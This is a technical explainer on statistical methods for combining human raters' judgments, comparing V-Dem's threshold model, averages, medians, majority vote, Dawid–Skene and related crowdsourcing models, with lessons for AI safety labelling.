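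Pemstein and colleagues describe 0.2 as a variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.45. Their printed code passes these parameters to a function that expects standard deviations, so the prior in use may be tighter. If 0.2 is a variance, the prior implies that the same threshold typically differs by about 0.6 between two raters from one country and by about 0.9 between raters from different countries. The countries' latent values have a spread of roughly 1, so V-Dem allows for substantial differences between raters but treats very large ones as unlikely.

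This structure uses information from a few bridge coders to estimate the thresholds of other raters from their country. Suppose the model estimates that one rater's threshold is 0.5 above the world average. It attributes half of that difference to the country and half to the rater, so before it uses a compatriot's own ratings, it estimates that the compatriot's threshold is 0.25 above the average. If four raters from the country averaged 0.5 above, that estimate would rise to 0.4. In a country with no links at all, the model's estimates of the raters' thresholds stay close to the world average. If those raters are all strict, the model will attribute most of the effect on their ratings to actual conditions in the country. Pemstein and colleagues report that between one and three countries have no links, depending on the question.

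The prior for latent values determines where each case's estimate starts. Many models of this type start every case at 0, the middle of the scale. V-Dem tried this and found that it pulled some countries' estimates towards the middle for no good reason. Raters scored the Netherlands highly on freedom from political killings for every period except the Nazi occupation, yet the model moved the estimates for the other periods down towards the middle. The estimate fell even in 2013–2014, the only period in which all the raters agreed that there were no political killings.

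The identification problem causes this too. Uniformly high ratings show that the country is above the raters' top thresholds, but not where those thresholds are. The country could be exceptionally free, or the raters could be exceptionally lenient. A prior centred on 0 favours the second explanation because it keeps the country near the middle.

V-Dem now starts each case from its average rating instead. It weights each rating by the rater's stated confidence, subtracts the average over all cases and divides by the standard deviation. The result, m, is the centre of the prior:

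z ~ Normal(m, 1)

With this change, 2013–2014 has the highest estimate in the Dutch series. The wide prior still lets the ratings move a case away from its average, given enough evidence about the raters' thresholds.

This approach in effect assumes that raters use the scale in the same way until the data show otherwise. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that where bridging is sparse, the model will neither detect nor correct differences between raters' thresholds. In the earlier example, the strict rater's 3 for X and the lenient rater's 3 for Y would give both replies the same starting point. With no shared cases to reveal who is strict, the model would leave them tied, so its comparison would be no better than averaging, though its output might look more sophisticated.

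V-Dem sometimes corrects the starting point directly. Historical experts, who rate a country's years before 1900, also score about twenty later years, typically 1900–1920, that the country's other raters have scored. Many historical experts give higher ratings than the others for the same years, probably because they are used to a period when most countries were less free. V-Dem uses the average difference over the shared years to adjust each historical expert's scores before setting the prior. Small jumps remain where one group of raters takes over from the other.

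### How much overlap an AI project needs

AI developers have an advantage over V-Dem because most raters can judge most chatbot replies. Assigning cases at random takes almost no extra work and gives raters similar sets of cases on average. In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, Uto (2020) notes that separate tests need no special links if the test takers, tasks and raters can all be assumed to come from the same distributions. Random assignment can make that assumption credible.

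Suppose 50 raters each score 200 randomly assigned replies, and both the replies' latent values and the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 1. If we could observe the raters' perceptions directly, we could compare two raters' averages to estimate the difference in their severity, with a standard error of 0.14. If both raters instead scored the same 20 replies, the standard error would be 0.32. A large random sample is therefore better than a small shared one for estimating overall severity.

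Shared cases are still useful. Assignment is no longer random when raters choose their own tasks or specialise in medicine or law. The model also can't estimate reliability unless several raters judge some of the same cases. In this example, having everyone rate the same 20 replies would add 1,000 ratings to the original 10,000.

Research on educational tests offers some guidance on how to arrange the overlap. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* found that results were most accurate when every rater judged everything, and biased in nested designs, where separate groups of raters judge separate groups of people. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared designs that need fewer ratings. If most cases can have only one rating, they recommend that all raters score the same set of cases to link their ratings. If every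 case can have two, it makes little difference whether raters share many cases with a few colleagues or a few cases with many.

No well-founded minimum exists for the number of links. Uto cites a common rule that separate tests should share at least five raters and five tasks, but notes that its originator did not justify it. In Kates and colleagues' data, a single exam graded by all three assistants usually cut the error in students' ranks by about half, and further shared exams helped less. These conditions were unusually favourable, however, because the graders differed mainly by a constant shift, which one exam can reveal. Estimating each rater's separate thresholds takes more cases, spread across the scale. A linking set of only harmless replies cannot show where raters separate mild from serious harm. Developers may have to write cases for the rare categories, as V-Dem does with vignettes.

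Batches also need links, and the simplest way to create them is to keep some raters from one batch to the next and mix a few old replies in with the new ones. The old replies have not changed, so a rater who now scores them lower has probably become stricter. Zhang and Esposito had to assume that this did not happen, but repeating old replies would let a developer check.

When raters are naturally divided into groups that judge different cases, researchers need to arrange some overlap between the groups. Having bilingual raters judge both contractors' prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference could have helped to show why one group gave firmer preferences than the other. Another option would be to translate a few prompts so that all raters could judge them, though this would work only if the translations were equivalent.

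V-Dem also tries to limit these differences from the start. Since 2020 it has asked new raters to score a country in 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well as in recent years, so that they have the whole range in mind. Pemstein and colleagues report that these raters' scores are closer to those of long-standing raters than earlier recruits' scores were. This was not a controlled experiment, and the newer recruits may have differed in other ways. Still, a labelling project could easily do the same by showing new raters examples from across the scale.

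These corrections require a dataset that records who gave each rating. Developers can't estimate severity from averages or majority labels alone. They can protect raters' privacy by replacing names with codes, and the corrections will still work if each person keeps the same code across batches. V-Dem stores names separately and publishes the individual ratings, even though some of its raters could be in danger if their governments identified them.

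## Does the model beat averaging in political data?

Nobody has a record of the true level of repression in every country, so researchers have mostly compared methods in simulations. They choose the true values, generate ratings from imaginary raters and measure how closely each method recovers those values. V-Dem's type of model usually does better than averaging when raters differ a lot, especially in reliability, but the two do about equally well when raters are fairly similar.

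### Six models on the same ratings

Marquardt and Pemstein first fitted six models to V-Dem's real ratings of freedom from political killings. Three assumed that all raters were equally reliable, and three estimated each rater's reliability. Within each group, one model gave all raters the same thresholds, one shifted all of a rater's thresholds together by a single severity number, and one estimated every threshold separately. The most complex model, with separate thresholds and reliabilities, is close to the one V-Dem uses.

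The six sets of estimates were similar, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, and the simplest model ranked countries almost exactly as the average did. The methods differed more in their uncertainty. In many years, the 95% confidence intervals around the average ratings for Turkey and Russia covered the whole five-category scale. In such intervals, a constant gap between a strict and a lenient rater counts as uncertainty about the country. Estimating reliability made the models' estimates for Russia much more certain but widened many of their intervals for Turkey, apparently because the models could not separate differences in raters' thresholds from rater error.

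The severity models differed most from the averages. They tended to place Canada higher than the other models did, and Germany lower. Canada's raters may be unusually strict because they mostly rate a country with almost no political killings. But Marquardt and Pemstein also suspected that these models sometimes assigned raters a severity they did not have, and the real data could not show which explanation was right.

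### Simulations with known answers

Marquardt and Pemstein kept V-Dem's real pattern of who rated what in their simulations, so the simulated raters overlapped as little as the real ones. They used each case's average rating as its true value, after rescaling these averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

They then varied the raters' reliability, which is β in V-Dem's model. Either every rater had a β of 1, or β varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 (medium) or 1 (large). At the large setting, which Marquardt and Pemstein call a "nightmare scenario", about one rater in six had a negative β and tended to give better ratings to worse countries.

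The raters' thresholds were either identical or differed in one of three ways. They could vary independently, vary but fall mainly on the strict or the lenient side, or all shift by the same amount. Each kind of difference had a medium and a large version, which made seven threshold settings and, with the three levels of reliability, 21 combinations. The researchers simulated each combination three times.

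The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimates and the truth. Perfect estimates would have an error of 0, and giving every country the same middling score would produce an error of 1. "Model" means the model with separate thresholds and reliabilities.

| Differences in thresholds | Mean, equal reliability | Model, equal reliability | Mean, medium variation | Model, medium variation | Mean, large variation | Model, large variation |
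|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Independent, medium | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Independent, large | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Strict or lenient side, medium | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Strict or lenient side, large | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Same shift, medium | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
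| Same shift, large | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

(The 0.48 may be a misprint, because the paper gives its range across the three simulations as 0.49 to 0.61.)

The model had a lower error than the mean in 17 of the 21 combinations, and all four exceptions had equally reliable raters. When the raters did not differ, the model's error was a third higher than the mean's. Marquardt and Pemstein describe the methods as roughly equivalent in such conditions, which slightly understates the mean's advantage. A model with separate thresholds but equal reliabilities had an error of 0.21, so about half of the extra error came from estimating reliabilities that did not vary.

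With medium variation in reliability and identical thresholds, the model barely beat the mean. It beat the mean by the most when reliability varied so much that some raters used the scale backwards. Such raters are more plausible among crowd workers than country experts, so the most extreme simulations may be more relevant to AI labelling than to V-Dem.

Part of the model's advantage comes from pulling noisy estimates toward the middle of the scale, which lowers their squared error, rather than from ranking cases better. A Bayesian model does this automatically, unlike a plain average. When raters were equally reliable but very strict or very lenient, the mean had an error of 0.62 and the model 0.48, but their correlations with the truth were much closer, at 0.69 and 0.73. Pulling the averages toward the middle by the right amount would have cut their error to about 0.52 without changing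 the order of any cases. When only reliability varied, and varied a lot, the correlations were 0.82 for the mean and 0.88 for the model, and most of the model's gain came from tracking the truth better.

### When a single severity number works better

The version with one severity number and one reliability per rater had the most consistent error, between 0.31 and 0.44 in all 21 combinations. It was a poor choice for similar raters, where the mean's error was as low as 0.18, but it was the best of the six models when thresholds shifted by large amounts. With equally reliable raters, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.91 for the model with separate thresholds. It also did better when large differences fell on the strict or lenient side.

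A single number is easier to estimate because every rating provides evidence about it. A rater who never uses the bottom two categories reveals little about their lowest threshold, but their other ratings can still show that they are strict. If the same strictness applies across the scale, the simpler model can use that evidence to estimate all of the rater's thresholds.

The models' priors also affected this comparison. In the severity models, the priors set a standard deviation of 0.5 both for differences between raters within a country and for differences between country averages. The models with separate thresholds used only 0.25 at each level, while the large differences in the simulation had a standard deviation of 1. The simulated raters were therefore almost impossible under these narrower priors, and wider ones might have improved the estimates. With medium shifts and equally reliable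 raters, however, the severity model had an error of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the model with separate thresholds, even though the ratings fitted the severity model's assumptions exactly. The severity model's wider priors may have led it to attribute too much of a country's ratings to the severity of its raters.

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The next table shows how often the intervals from the model with separate thresholds and reliabilities contained it.

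| Differences in thresholds | Equal reliability | Medium variation | Large variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Independent, medium | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Independent, large | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| Strict or lenient side, medium | 89% | 90% | 93% |
| Strict or lenient side, large | 76% | 80% | 85% |
| Same shift, medium | 87% | 78% | 91% |
| Same shift, large | 61% | 75% | 60% |

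The model's intervals were slightly too narrow even in easy conditions, and with large shifts, up to 40% of them missed the true value. The severity model's intervals contained it 82% to 91% of the time in every combination. Marquardt and Pemstein do not report the same figure for intervals around the mean, so these simulations do not show whether those intervals are worse than the model's.

In the version published in 2018, Marquardt and Pemstein also varied how much the raters overlapped. With as much overlap as possible, their models did at least as well as averaging, and much better when raters differed a lot. The models also substantially outperformed averaging when no raters linked different countries. Raters within each country still judged the same cases, which is probably how the models could identify the unreliable ones. The result therefore doesn't contradict the argument that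 severity can't be compared between unconnected groups.

All these simulations generated ratings with the threshold formula that the models assume. A fairer test would also simulate raters under the assumptions of rival methods.

### Aldrich–McKelvey scaling

John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey published one such method in 1977 and applied it to the US presidential elections of 1968 and 1972. It assumes that a rater's answers follow a straight line:

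rating = shift + stretch × latent value + error

The shift represents the rater's severity, and the stretch represents how far apart the rater places cases that differ by a given amount. Newer versions also estimate the size of each rater's errors, so each rater has three parameters regardless of the number of categories. V-Dem's model uses five per rater for a five-category scale.

Separate thresholds can represent both a rater who avoids the ends of the scale and one who distinguishes finely between isolated and occasional killings but puts everything worse into one broad category. The straight line can represent only the first, because it implies that each rater's categories are equally wide.

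### The case for the median

A simpler proposal is to replace the mean with the median, the middle rating when the ratings are sorted. Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, argue that the mean is biased for cases near the ends of a scale. Suppose a political party's true position is 10 on a 0-to-10 scale, and three raters perceive it as 9, 10 and 11. The third has to answer 10, so the mean is 9.67 while the median is 10. At the end of the scale, errors can only pull the mean towards the middle, so adding more raters of the same kind does not remove the bias.

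The mean can also mislead when raters disagree. In a European survey of experts on party positions, the average rating placed France's National Front on the centre-right of economic policy, close to Poland's Civic Platform. Experts largely agreed about the Polish party, but their ratings of the French one covered almost the entire scale, with most near one end or the other and very few near the average. Some may have seen its support for state intervention as left-wing, and others its populism as right-wing. The median represents the ratings better if one group is a clear majority, but no single number can represent an even split.

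In their own simulation, Lindstädt and colleagues gave 100 parties true positions spread evenly from 0 to 10 and had 5, 10, 15 or 20 simulated experts rate them. They repeated this 1,000 times and tested whether a one-point difference in the summary rating matched a one-point difference in the true positions. The median came very close at every panel size, while the mean was consistently off. In another version, some experts rated some of the extreme parties as if left and right were swapped. This made all the summaries less accurate, and the mean worsened most.

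This test checks the scale of the estimates but not how far individual estimates fall from the truth. The median discards much of the information in the ratings, which makes it noisy on small panels. If five raters' errors follow a normal distribution, the variance of their median is about 1.4 times that of their mean. The median is also coarser than the mean, with only five possible values instead of 21 when five raters use five categories.

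Lindstädt and colleagues rightly object that Aldrich–McKelvey scaling does not account for truncation at the ends of the scale. The objection does not apply to V-Dem's model, because its end categories are open-ended.

### Testing each method on its rivals' terms

Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, compared the methods on simulated ratings. They used V-Dem's thresholds to generate some ratings and Aldrich and McKelvey's straight line to generate others. The true values either followed a bell curve or were spread more evenly within fixed limits, as Lindstädt and colleagues had assumed. Raters had either low or high error, which included both random error and differences in using the scale. These choices made eight combinations, based on the pattern of ratings that 1,445 V-Dem raters had given.

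When error was low, the mean, Aldrich–McKelvey scaling and the threshold model were about equally accurate. When error was high, each model beat the mean, even on ratings generated from the other model's formula. The two models were similarly accurate, but the threshold model's intervals contained the true value more often in some conditions.

The researchers calculated the median's uncertainty by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the existing ratings and recalculating the median. The median slightly outperformed the other methods in the conditions closest to those Lindstädt and colleagues described, with evenly spread true values, linear ratings and little error. It did worse than the plain mean in most other conditions. On V-Dem's real ratings for Turkey, the mean shows a gradual improvement in freedom from political killings between 1980 and 2001, while the median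 shows a single jump in 1990.

The successful models were all hierarchical, meaning they used information from other raters to estimate each rater's habits. Versions that estimated each rater separately never did better and often did worse, probably because each rater provided too little data. A developer with 20 or 30 ratings per person can expect the same problem. Larger panels would probably narrow the gaps between all the methods.

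### Does the choice change research findings?

Better estimates matter most if they lead to different conclusions. Lindstädt and colleagues repeated a published analysis of whether voters notice when parties change their positions on European integration. The original study, which used mean expert ratings, estimated an effect of 0.263. The estimate fell to 0.150 with the median and to 0.107 with the mode (the most common rating). Neither of these smaller estimates was statistically significant.

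The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mean because Lindstädt and colleagues bootstrapped the median and the mode but not the original mean. Resampling a small panel adds noise to the ratings, and noise in an explanatory variable usually pulls its estimated effect towards zero. Some of the drop may therefore come from the bootstrap. But the estimate also fell, to 0.215, when they kept the mean and excluded the parties on which experts disagreed most.

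*How and How Much Does Expert Error Matter?* (Marquardt 2020) examines this problem in peace research. Its working-paper version describes simulations in which discrimination against identity groups made the outbreak of conflict more likely. Almost every aggregation method found this positive relationship. Point estimates from V-Dem's type of model and plain averages gave similar and fairly robust results in most simulations, while the median was among the least robust methods.

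The best method was a structural equation model, which estimates the latent values and their relationship with conflict together. It takes into account that some countries' values are much less certain than others'. Keeping only a rating model's point estimates discards that information, which may be one reason the more complex model did little better than averaging here. An AI developer who turns each posterior distribution into a single label before training would lose the same information.

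### What predicts a rater's reliability

If the model's reliability estimates are meaningful, they should be higher for knowledgeable and attentive raters and should not depend on irrelevant characteristics. In *What makes experts reliable?*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019) tested this on six randomly chosen V-Dem questions. They were particularly concerned about gender. Most V-Dem raters are men, and if women perceived some cases differently in ways that thresholds could not capture, the model would treat the difference as random error and give women less weight.

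Estimated reliability did not differ consistently between men and women, or between raters who lived in the country being rated and those who did not. It was also unrelated to the number of years a person had rated. Raters who were more confident in their answers had higher estimated reliability on most questions. Those who had called Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic in a separate questionnaire tended to have lower reliability on four of the six questions. This supports the model, because those answers were not used to estimate reliability. It also suggests that a few questions with obvious answers can help identify weak raters.

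The most consistent predictor of reliability was how much a rater's scores varied. Marquardt and colleagues interpret this as a sign of attentiveness, since most countries change over time. But the relationship may be partly built into the model, because someone who gives every case the same score provides no evidence of following the latent value, whether they are inattentive or accurately describing a country that never changed. The country and year being rated also explained much of the variation in reliability, so a low estimate can reflect hard cases as well as a poor rater.

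### Errors that all raters share

None of these studies tests what happens when raters share the same error. Marquardt and Pemstein centred their simulated raters' differences in strictness on zero, so the raters had no general tendency to be too strict or too lenient. They also took the simulations' true values from average ratings. If all of V-Dem's real raters had overestimated one country's freedom from political killings, that overestimate would have counted as the true value. The results therefore show how well a method recovers values from raters who differ, but not whether V-Dem's raters are right.

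Marquardt and Pemstein point out that neither agreement nor reliability establishes validity, which is whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to. To address shared errors, they prefer recruiting raters who are unlikely to be biased, or whose biases differ, though they admit that this is hard to do and to check.

Shared bias is especially misleading when it changes over time. Suppose that raters everywhere become stricter by the same amount after 2015. V-Dem's model treats each rater's thresholds as fixed, so its estimates would show a worldwide decline in freedom even if none had occurred. Averages would fall too, so choosing between the two methods cannot solve the problem.

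Political scientists have debated whether something like this has happened. V-Dem and several other datasets that rely on expert judgment show democracy declining around the world in recent years. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, but could not rule out that leaders were undermining democracy in subtler ways that only experts would detect. V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators capture only part of what democracy means, and disputed that changing bias explains the trend. The first objection is reasonable, since a government can hold elections, and occasionally lose one, while intimidating judges and journalists. But indicators that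 miss such behavior cannot fully validate the expert ratings.

Repeating the same anchoring vignettes over several years would help detect changes in raters' thresholds, but it would not show whether alarming news coverage had made raters perceive real countries as worse than they are. Developers can check for both kinds of change by having raters rate old chatbot replies again, because the raters then see the whole original case rather than an invented substitute.

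## Majority vote and the rival statistical models

When raters choose between categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", AI developers usually combine their answers by majority vote. The rival statistical models come mostly from research on crowdsourcing, in which many people label material online for small payments. Each model estimates some of the raters' habits but not others.

### What a majority vote measures

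Suppose raters perceive harm perfectly on a scale from 0 to 1, and each calls a case unsafe if its harm exceeds their own threshold. The majority then says "unsafe" exactly when the harm exceeds the median threshold of the raters who happened to see the case. Raters with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would label a case with a harm of 0.6 "unsafe", because their median threshold is 0.5. Replacing the first rater with one whose threshold is 0.9 would change the label to "safe", because the median would rise to 0.9.

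In both panels, a rater with a threshold of 0.5 said "unsafe" and a rater with a threshold of 0.9 said "safe". Someone who knew the thresholds would conclude from either panel that the harm lies between 0.5 and 0.9, but majority vote gives the two panels opposite labels.

Larger panels reduce the problem, but slowly. If 60% of all available raters have thresholds below 0.6, a random panel of three calls this case unsafe about 65% of the time, a panel of five 68%, and a panel of 25 about 85%. The arbitrariness comes from sparse designs, in which different people rate different cases. When the same people rate every case, the median threshold stays the same and the labels are at least consistent with one another.

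### Weighting raters by accuracy

Real raters also make mistakes, and some make more than others. Suppose that one rater, who is right 90% of the time, says "unsafe", while two raters who are each right 60% of the time say "safe". Assume that safe and unsafe cases are equally common, that each rater is equally accurate on both, and that their errors are independent. The first rater's answer is nine times as likely if the case is unsafe (0.9 against 0.1). Each of the other two answers is 1.5 times as likely if the case is safe (0.6 against 0.4), so together they are 2.25 times as likely. The odds that the case is unsafe are therefore 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8, even though the majority said "safe".

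The logarithms of these odds can be added up as weighted votes. A rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 at 90% and 0.41 at 60%, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the stronger one. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer. Majority vote is the special case in which all raters are equally accurate and better than chance.

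The calculation also depends on how common unsafe cases are. If only one case in ten is unsafe, the same three answers give a probability of 0.31 that this case is unsafe.

Weighting makes little difference when all the raters are good. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (a 2024 paper on image labelling) simulated ten fairly accurate raters with five labels on each case. Majority vote got 0.86% of the labels wrong and weighted voting 0.83%.

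### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Nobody knows the raters' accuracy in advance, so most methods alternate between guessing the right answers and scoring the raters against those guesses. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three raters who judged whether pairs of product names referred to the same product.

| Pair | Truth | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
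|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | different | no answer | same |
| 2 | different | same | different | different |
| 3 | different | same | different | different |
| 4 | different | different | same | different |
| 5 | different | different | same | different |
| 6 | same | different | different | same |

Majority vote ties on pair 1 and gets pair 6 wrong. The method in the example starts with equal weights and breaks the tie at random, which happens to give "same". Compared with these provisional answers, raters 1, 2 and 3 made three, two and one mistakes, which the method converts into weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. Rater 3 then outvotes the other two on pair 6, and all six answers are correct.

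The example also shows that the procedure can be fragile. If the tie had gone the other way, each rater would have had two mistakes, and there would have been no reason to prefer one over another. A single tie matters less in a larger dataset, but a bad starting point can still lead to a bad result.

### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a more detailed version of this idea for combining error-prone clinical records about patients. Their model gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. Each row stands for one true category and lists the probability that the rater will give each possible answer.

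A strict safety rater might call 95% of unsafe cases unsafe, but also 40% of safe ones. An "unsafe" label from this rater multiplies the odds that the case is unsafe by only 2.4 (0.95 divided by 0.40), while a "safe" label divides them by 12 (0.60 divided by 0.05). The table therefore corrects for the rater's severity even though the model contains no thresholds.

Estimation starts from the votes, so if two of three raters flag a case, the model provisionally counts it as two-thirds unsafe and one-third safe. It then fills in each rater's table from these fractions. To estimate how often a rater flags unsafe cases, it adds up the "unsafe" fractions of the cases the rater flagged and divides by the sum of the "unsafe" fractions of all the cases the rater saw. Averaging each category's fractions over all cases gives that category's overall frequency.

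Next, the model updates each case's fractions. For each possible category, it multiplies the category's overall frequency by the probability, according to the tables, that the raters would have answered as they did if that category were the true one. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The model alternates between this step and the previous one until the numbers stop changing, a procedure called expectation–maximization, or EM.

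Dawid–Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true category. This assumption is doubtful for harm ratings, because a barely unsafe reply can mislead several raters at once.

### MACE, GLAD and the many-facet Rasch model

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that each rater reports the true category with some probability, which differs between raters, and otherwise ignores the case. A rater who ignores the case follows personal habits, such as nearly always clicking the first option (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018, *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*).

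This describes a careless crowd worker well. It is less suited to a rater who confuses mild harm with moderate harm but never with no harm, because in MACE the wrong answers do not depend on the truth. With only two categories, however, MACE can reproduce the error table of any rater who is better than chance. In MACE, the strict rater above would be someone who judges 55% of cases correctly and flags 89% of the rest without looking, which implies the same probabilities as the Dawid–Skene table.

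GLAD lets cases differ in difficulty, which Dawid–Skene and MACE do not. Its formula for a yes-or-no question is:

Pr(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−dq))

Here q is the rater's ability and d is how easy the case is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when d is 1, but only 62% when d is 0.25. As d approaches zero, every rater gets closer to guessing. GLAD can therefore represent borderline cases but not a rater's severity, because it gives each rater the same chance of being right whether the case is safe or unsafe.

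The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing and does estimate severity. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give its basic equation:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability of a rating of k. B is the latent value of the case, and D is the difficulty of the criterion. C is the rater's severity, so a higher C means lower ratings on a quality scale. F_k marks the step from category k − 1 to category k. If an average rater is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4, a rater whose severity is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 3 as a 4.

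One version of the model lets the steps differ between criteria but treats them, and reliability, as the same for all raters. As a result, when every rater scores every case on every criterion, the model ranks the cases exactly as their average ratings do. It improves on averages in sparse designs, where it can adjust for who rated what. Niu and colleagues warn that these adjustments are valid only if the raters are sufficiently connected and the model fits the data.

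Xu and Jurgens place Dawid–Skene, MACE and GLAD in one family because all three assume that each case has a single true label and treat disagreement as error. CROWDLAB, a newer model in the family, treats a trained classifier's prediction as another rater's label, which helps when each case has few labels. NUTMEG, also newer, relaxes the assumption of a single true label by estimating one for each demographic group.

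### How many numbers each model needs

For a scale with K categories, a Dawid–Skene table has K rows, each containing K probabilities that add up to 1. Only K − 1 probabilities in each row are free, so the model has K(K − 1) free parameters per rater. An ordinal item response model such as V-Dem's has K − 1 thresholds and one reliability per rater, or K parameters in total.

| Model | Numbers per rater | Two categories | Five categories |
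|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many-facet Rasch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GLAD | 1, plus 1 per case | 1 | not defined by the formula above |
| MACE | K | 2 | 5 |
| Ordinal IRT | K | 2 | 5 |
| Dawid–Skene | K(K − 1) | 2 | 20 |

The ordinal model needs far fewer parameters than Dawid–Skene on a five-point scale because it uses the order of the categories. If a rater tends to give 4s where others give 3s, the model implies that the rater is unlikely to answer 1. Dawid–Skene estimates each of these tendencies separately, so it can also handle categories with no order, such as types of harm, and raters who use the scale in unusual ways.

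The extra numbers are hard to estimate when each rater judges few items. HelpSteer3-Preference has six grades of preference, so each rater's Dawid–Skene table would contain 30 free numbers, at least as many as the comparisons the average rater made.

The difference disappears when labels are binary. A rater's Dawid–Skene table then consists of the rates at which the rater flags unsafe cases and safe cases. If all unsafe cases are equally harmful, all safe cases are equally harmless, and the rater is better than chance, each pair of rates corresponds to exactly one threshold and one reliability. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proved that under these conditions the two approaches need the same number of cases to reach the same accuracy.

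Ordinal models therefore add little once a developer has reduced the ratings to "safe" and "unsafe". They may still help if harm varies continuously, because they can represent errors that cluster around the boundary. But Dawid–Skene is simpler to fit and can provide most of the benefit of correcting for strict and unreliable raters. The case for a V-Dem-style model is stronger when the original graded ratings are available.

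### How the models perform on crowdsourced data

Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five real datasets with reference answers. The table shows the percentage of cases that each of three of these methods labelled correctly.

| Task | Answers per case | Majority vote | GLAD | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two descriptions match the same product? | 3 | 89.66 | 92.20 | 93.66 |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.31 | 95.20 | 96.00 |
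| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4.9 | 54.19 | 53.59 | 61.30 |
| How adult is a website's content? | 8.4 | 36.04 | 36.47 | 36.05 |

The gain on product matching is larger than it looks. About 88% of the pairs were different products, so a method that always answered "different" would have been 88% accurate. Dawid–Skene reached 72% and majority vote 59% on the F1 score, which measures how well a method finds the true matches without adding false ones. Raters can rule out a match as soon as they spot one discrepancy, but they have to check everything to confirm one. They were therefore much better at recognising different products than identical ones, and a table of error rates can represent that imbalance. Safety raters may have a similar imbalance if harmful replies are rare and easy to miss.

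On the website task, all ten methods scored between 35% and 37%, so uneven reliability was probably not the main problem. Most raters may have drawn the lines between "general audience", "parental guidance" and "restricted" in different places from whoever set the reference labels. No method that infers the truth from the raters' agreement can correct for that.

More complicated models were not consistently better. GLAD took more than 90 minutes on the document task, compared with about 11 seconds for Dawid–Skene, and did slightly worse than majority vote. A method that gives each rater a single accuracy scored only 48% on the same task, but 55% when the researchers started it from each rater's simulated performance on 20 questions with known answers. Dawid–Skene's score barely changed when it was started the same way, so known answers seem most useful for methods that are prone to bad starting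 points.

In the fifth dataset, raters scored the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100. The plain mean came closest to the reference scores, with an average error of 12.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the median and between 12.2 and 16.4 for three models that weight raters by quality. None of those three models estimates rater severity, and none of the methods tested on the website task used the order of its categories. The results therefore do not test V-Dem's approach, but they are a reason for caution about estimating reliability from limited data.

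Later comparisons are mixed. *Truth Inference at Scale* (a 2019 study of highly redundant labels) found that majority vote beat most models on many real crowdsourced datasets, and that error tables were most useful when labels were scarce or poor. With many decent labels per case, the majority is usually right, and estimating extra parameters can add more error than it removes. This can't fully explain the result, since Dawid–Skene improved on majority vote even with 20 answers per tweet. *To Aggregate or Not?* (a 2022 analysis of noisy labels) found that EM-based aggregation often leaves fewer wrong labels than majority vote, though it takes much longer.

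To see how models should handle raters with little data, Paun and colleagues compared models that treat all raters as identical, models that estimate each rater separately, and hierarchical models, which estimate each rater partly from other raters' data. Models that distinguished between raters generally did better, but those that estimated each rater separately could overfit to chance patterns in a rater's labels. In one of the four datasets, collected through an online game, half of the 294 players had labelled 13 cases or fewer. With four categories, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 12 numbers for each player. A hierarchical version avoids most of the overfitting.

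The amount of data also mattered in Ahn's recent tests on AI judges, where Dawid–Skene did worse than the mean on sets of 50 cases but better on the full datasets.

### Training on every label

A developer can train a classifier without first aggregating the raters' labels. Each label becomes a separate training example, so a case with two "unsafe" labels and one "safe" label appears three times in the training data.

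*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training a simple classifier on every rater's binary label with training it on the majority vote. If the classifier's assumptions about rater error are right, the variance in its decision boundary falls roughly in proportion to the number of raters per case when all the labels are used, but only in proportion to the square root of that number under majority vote. Going from one rater to nine would cut the variance to about a ninth with separate labels, but only to about a third with majority labels. The difference arises because majority vote records a vote of five to four and a vote of nine to none as the same label.

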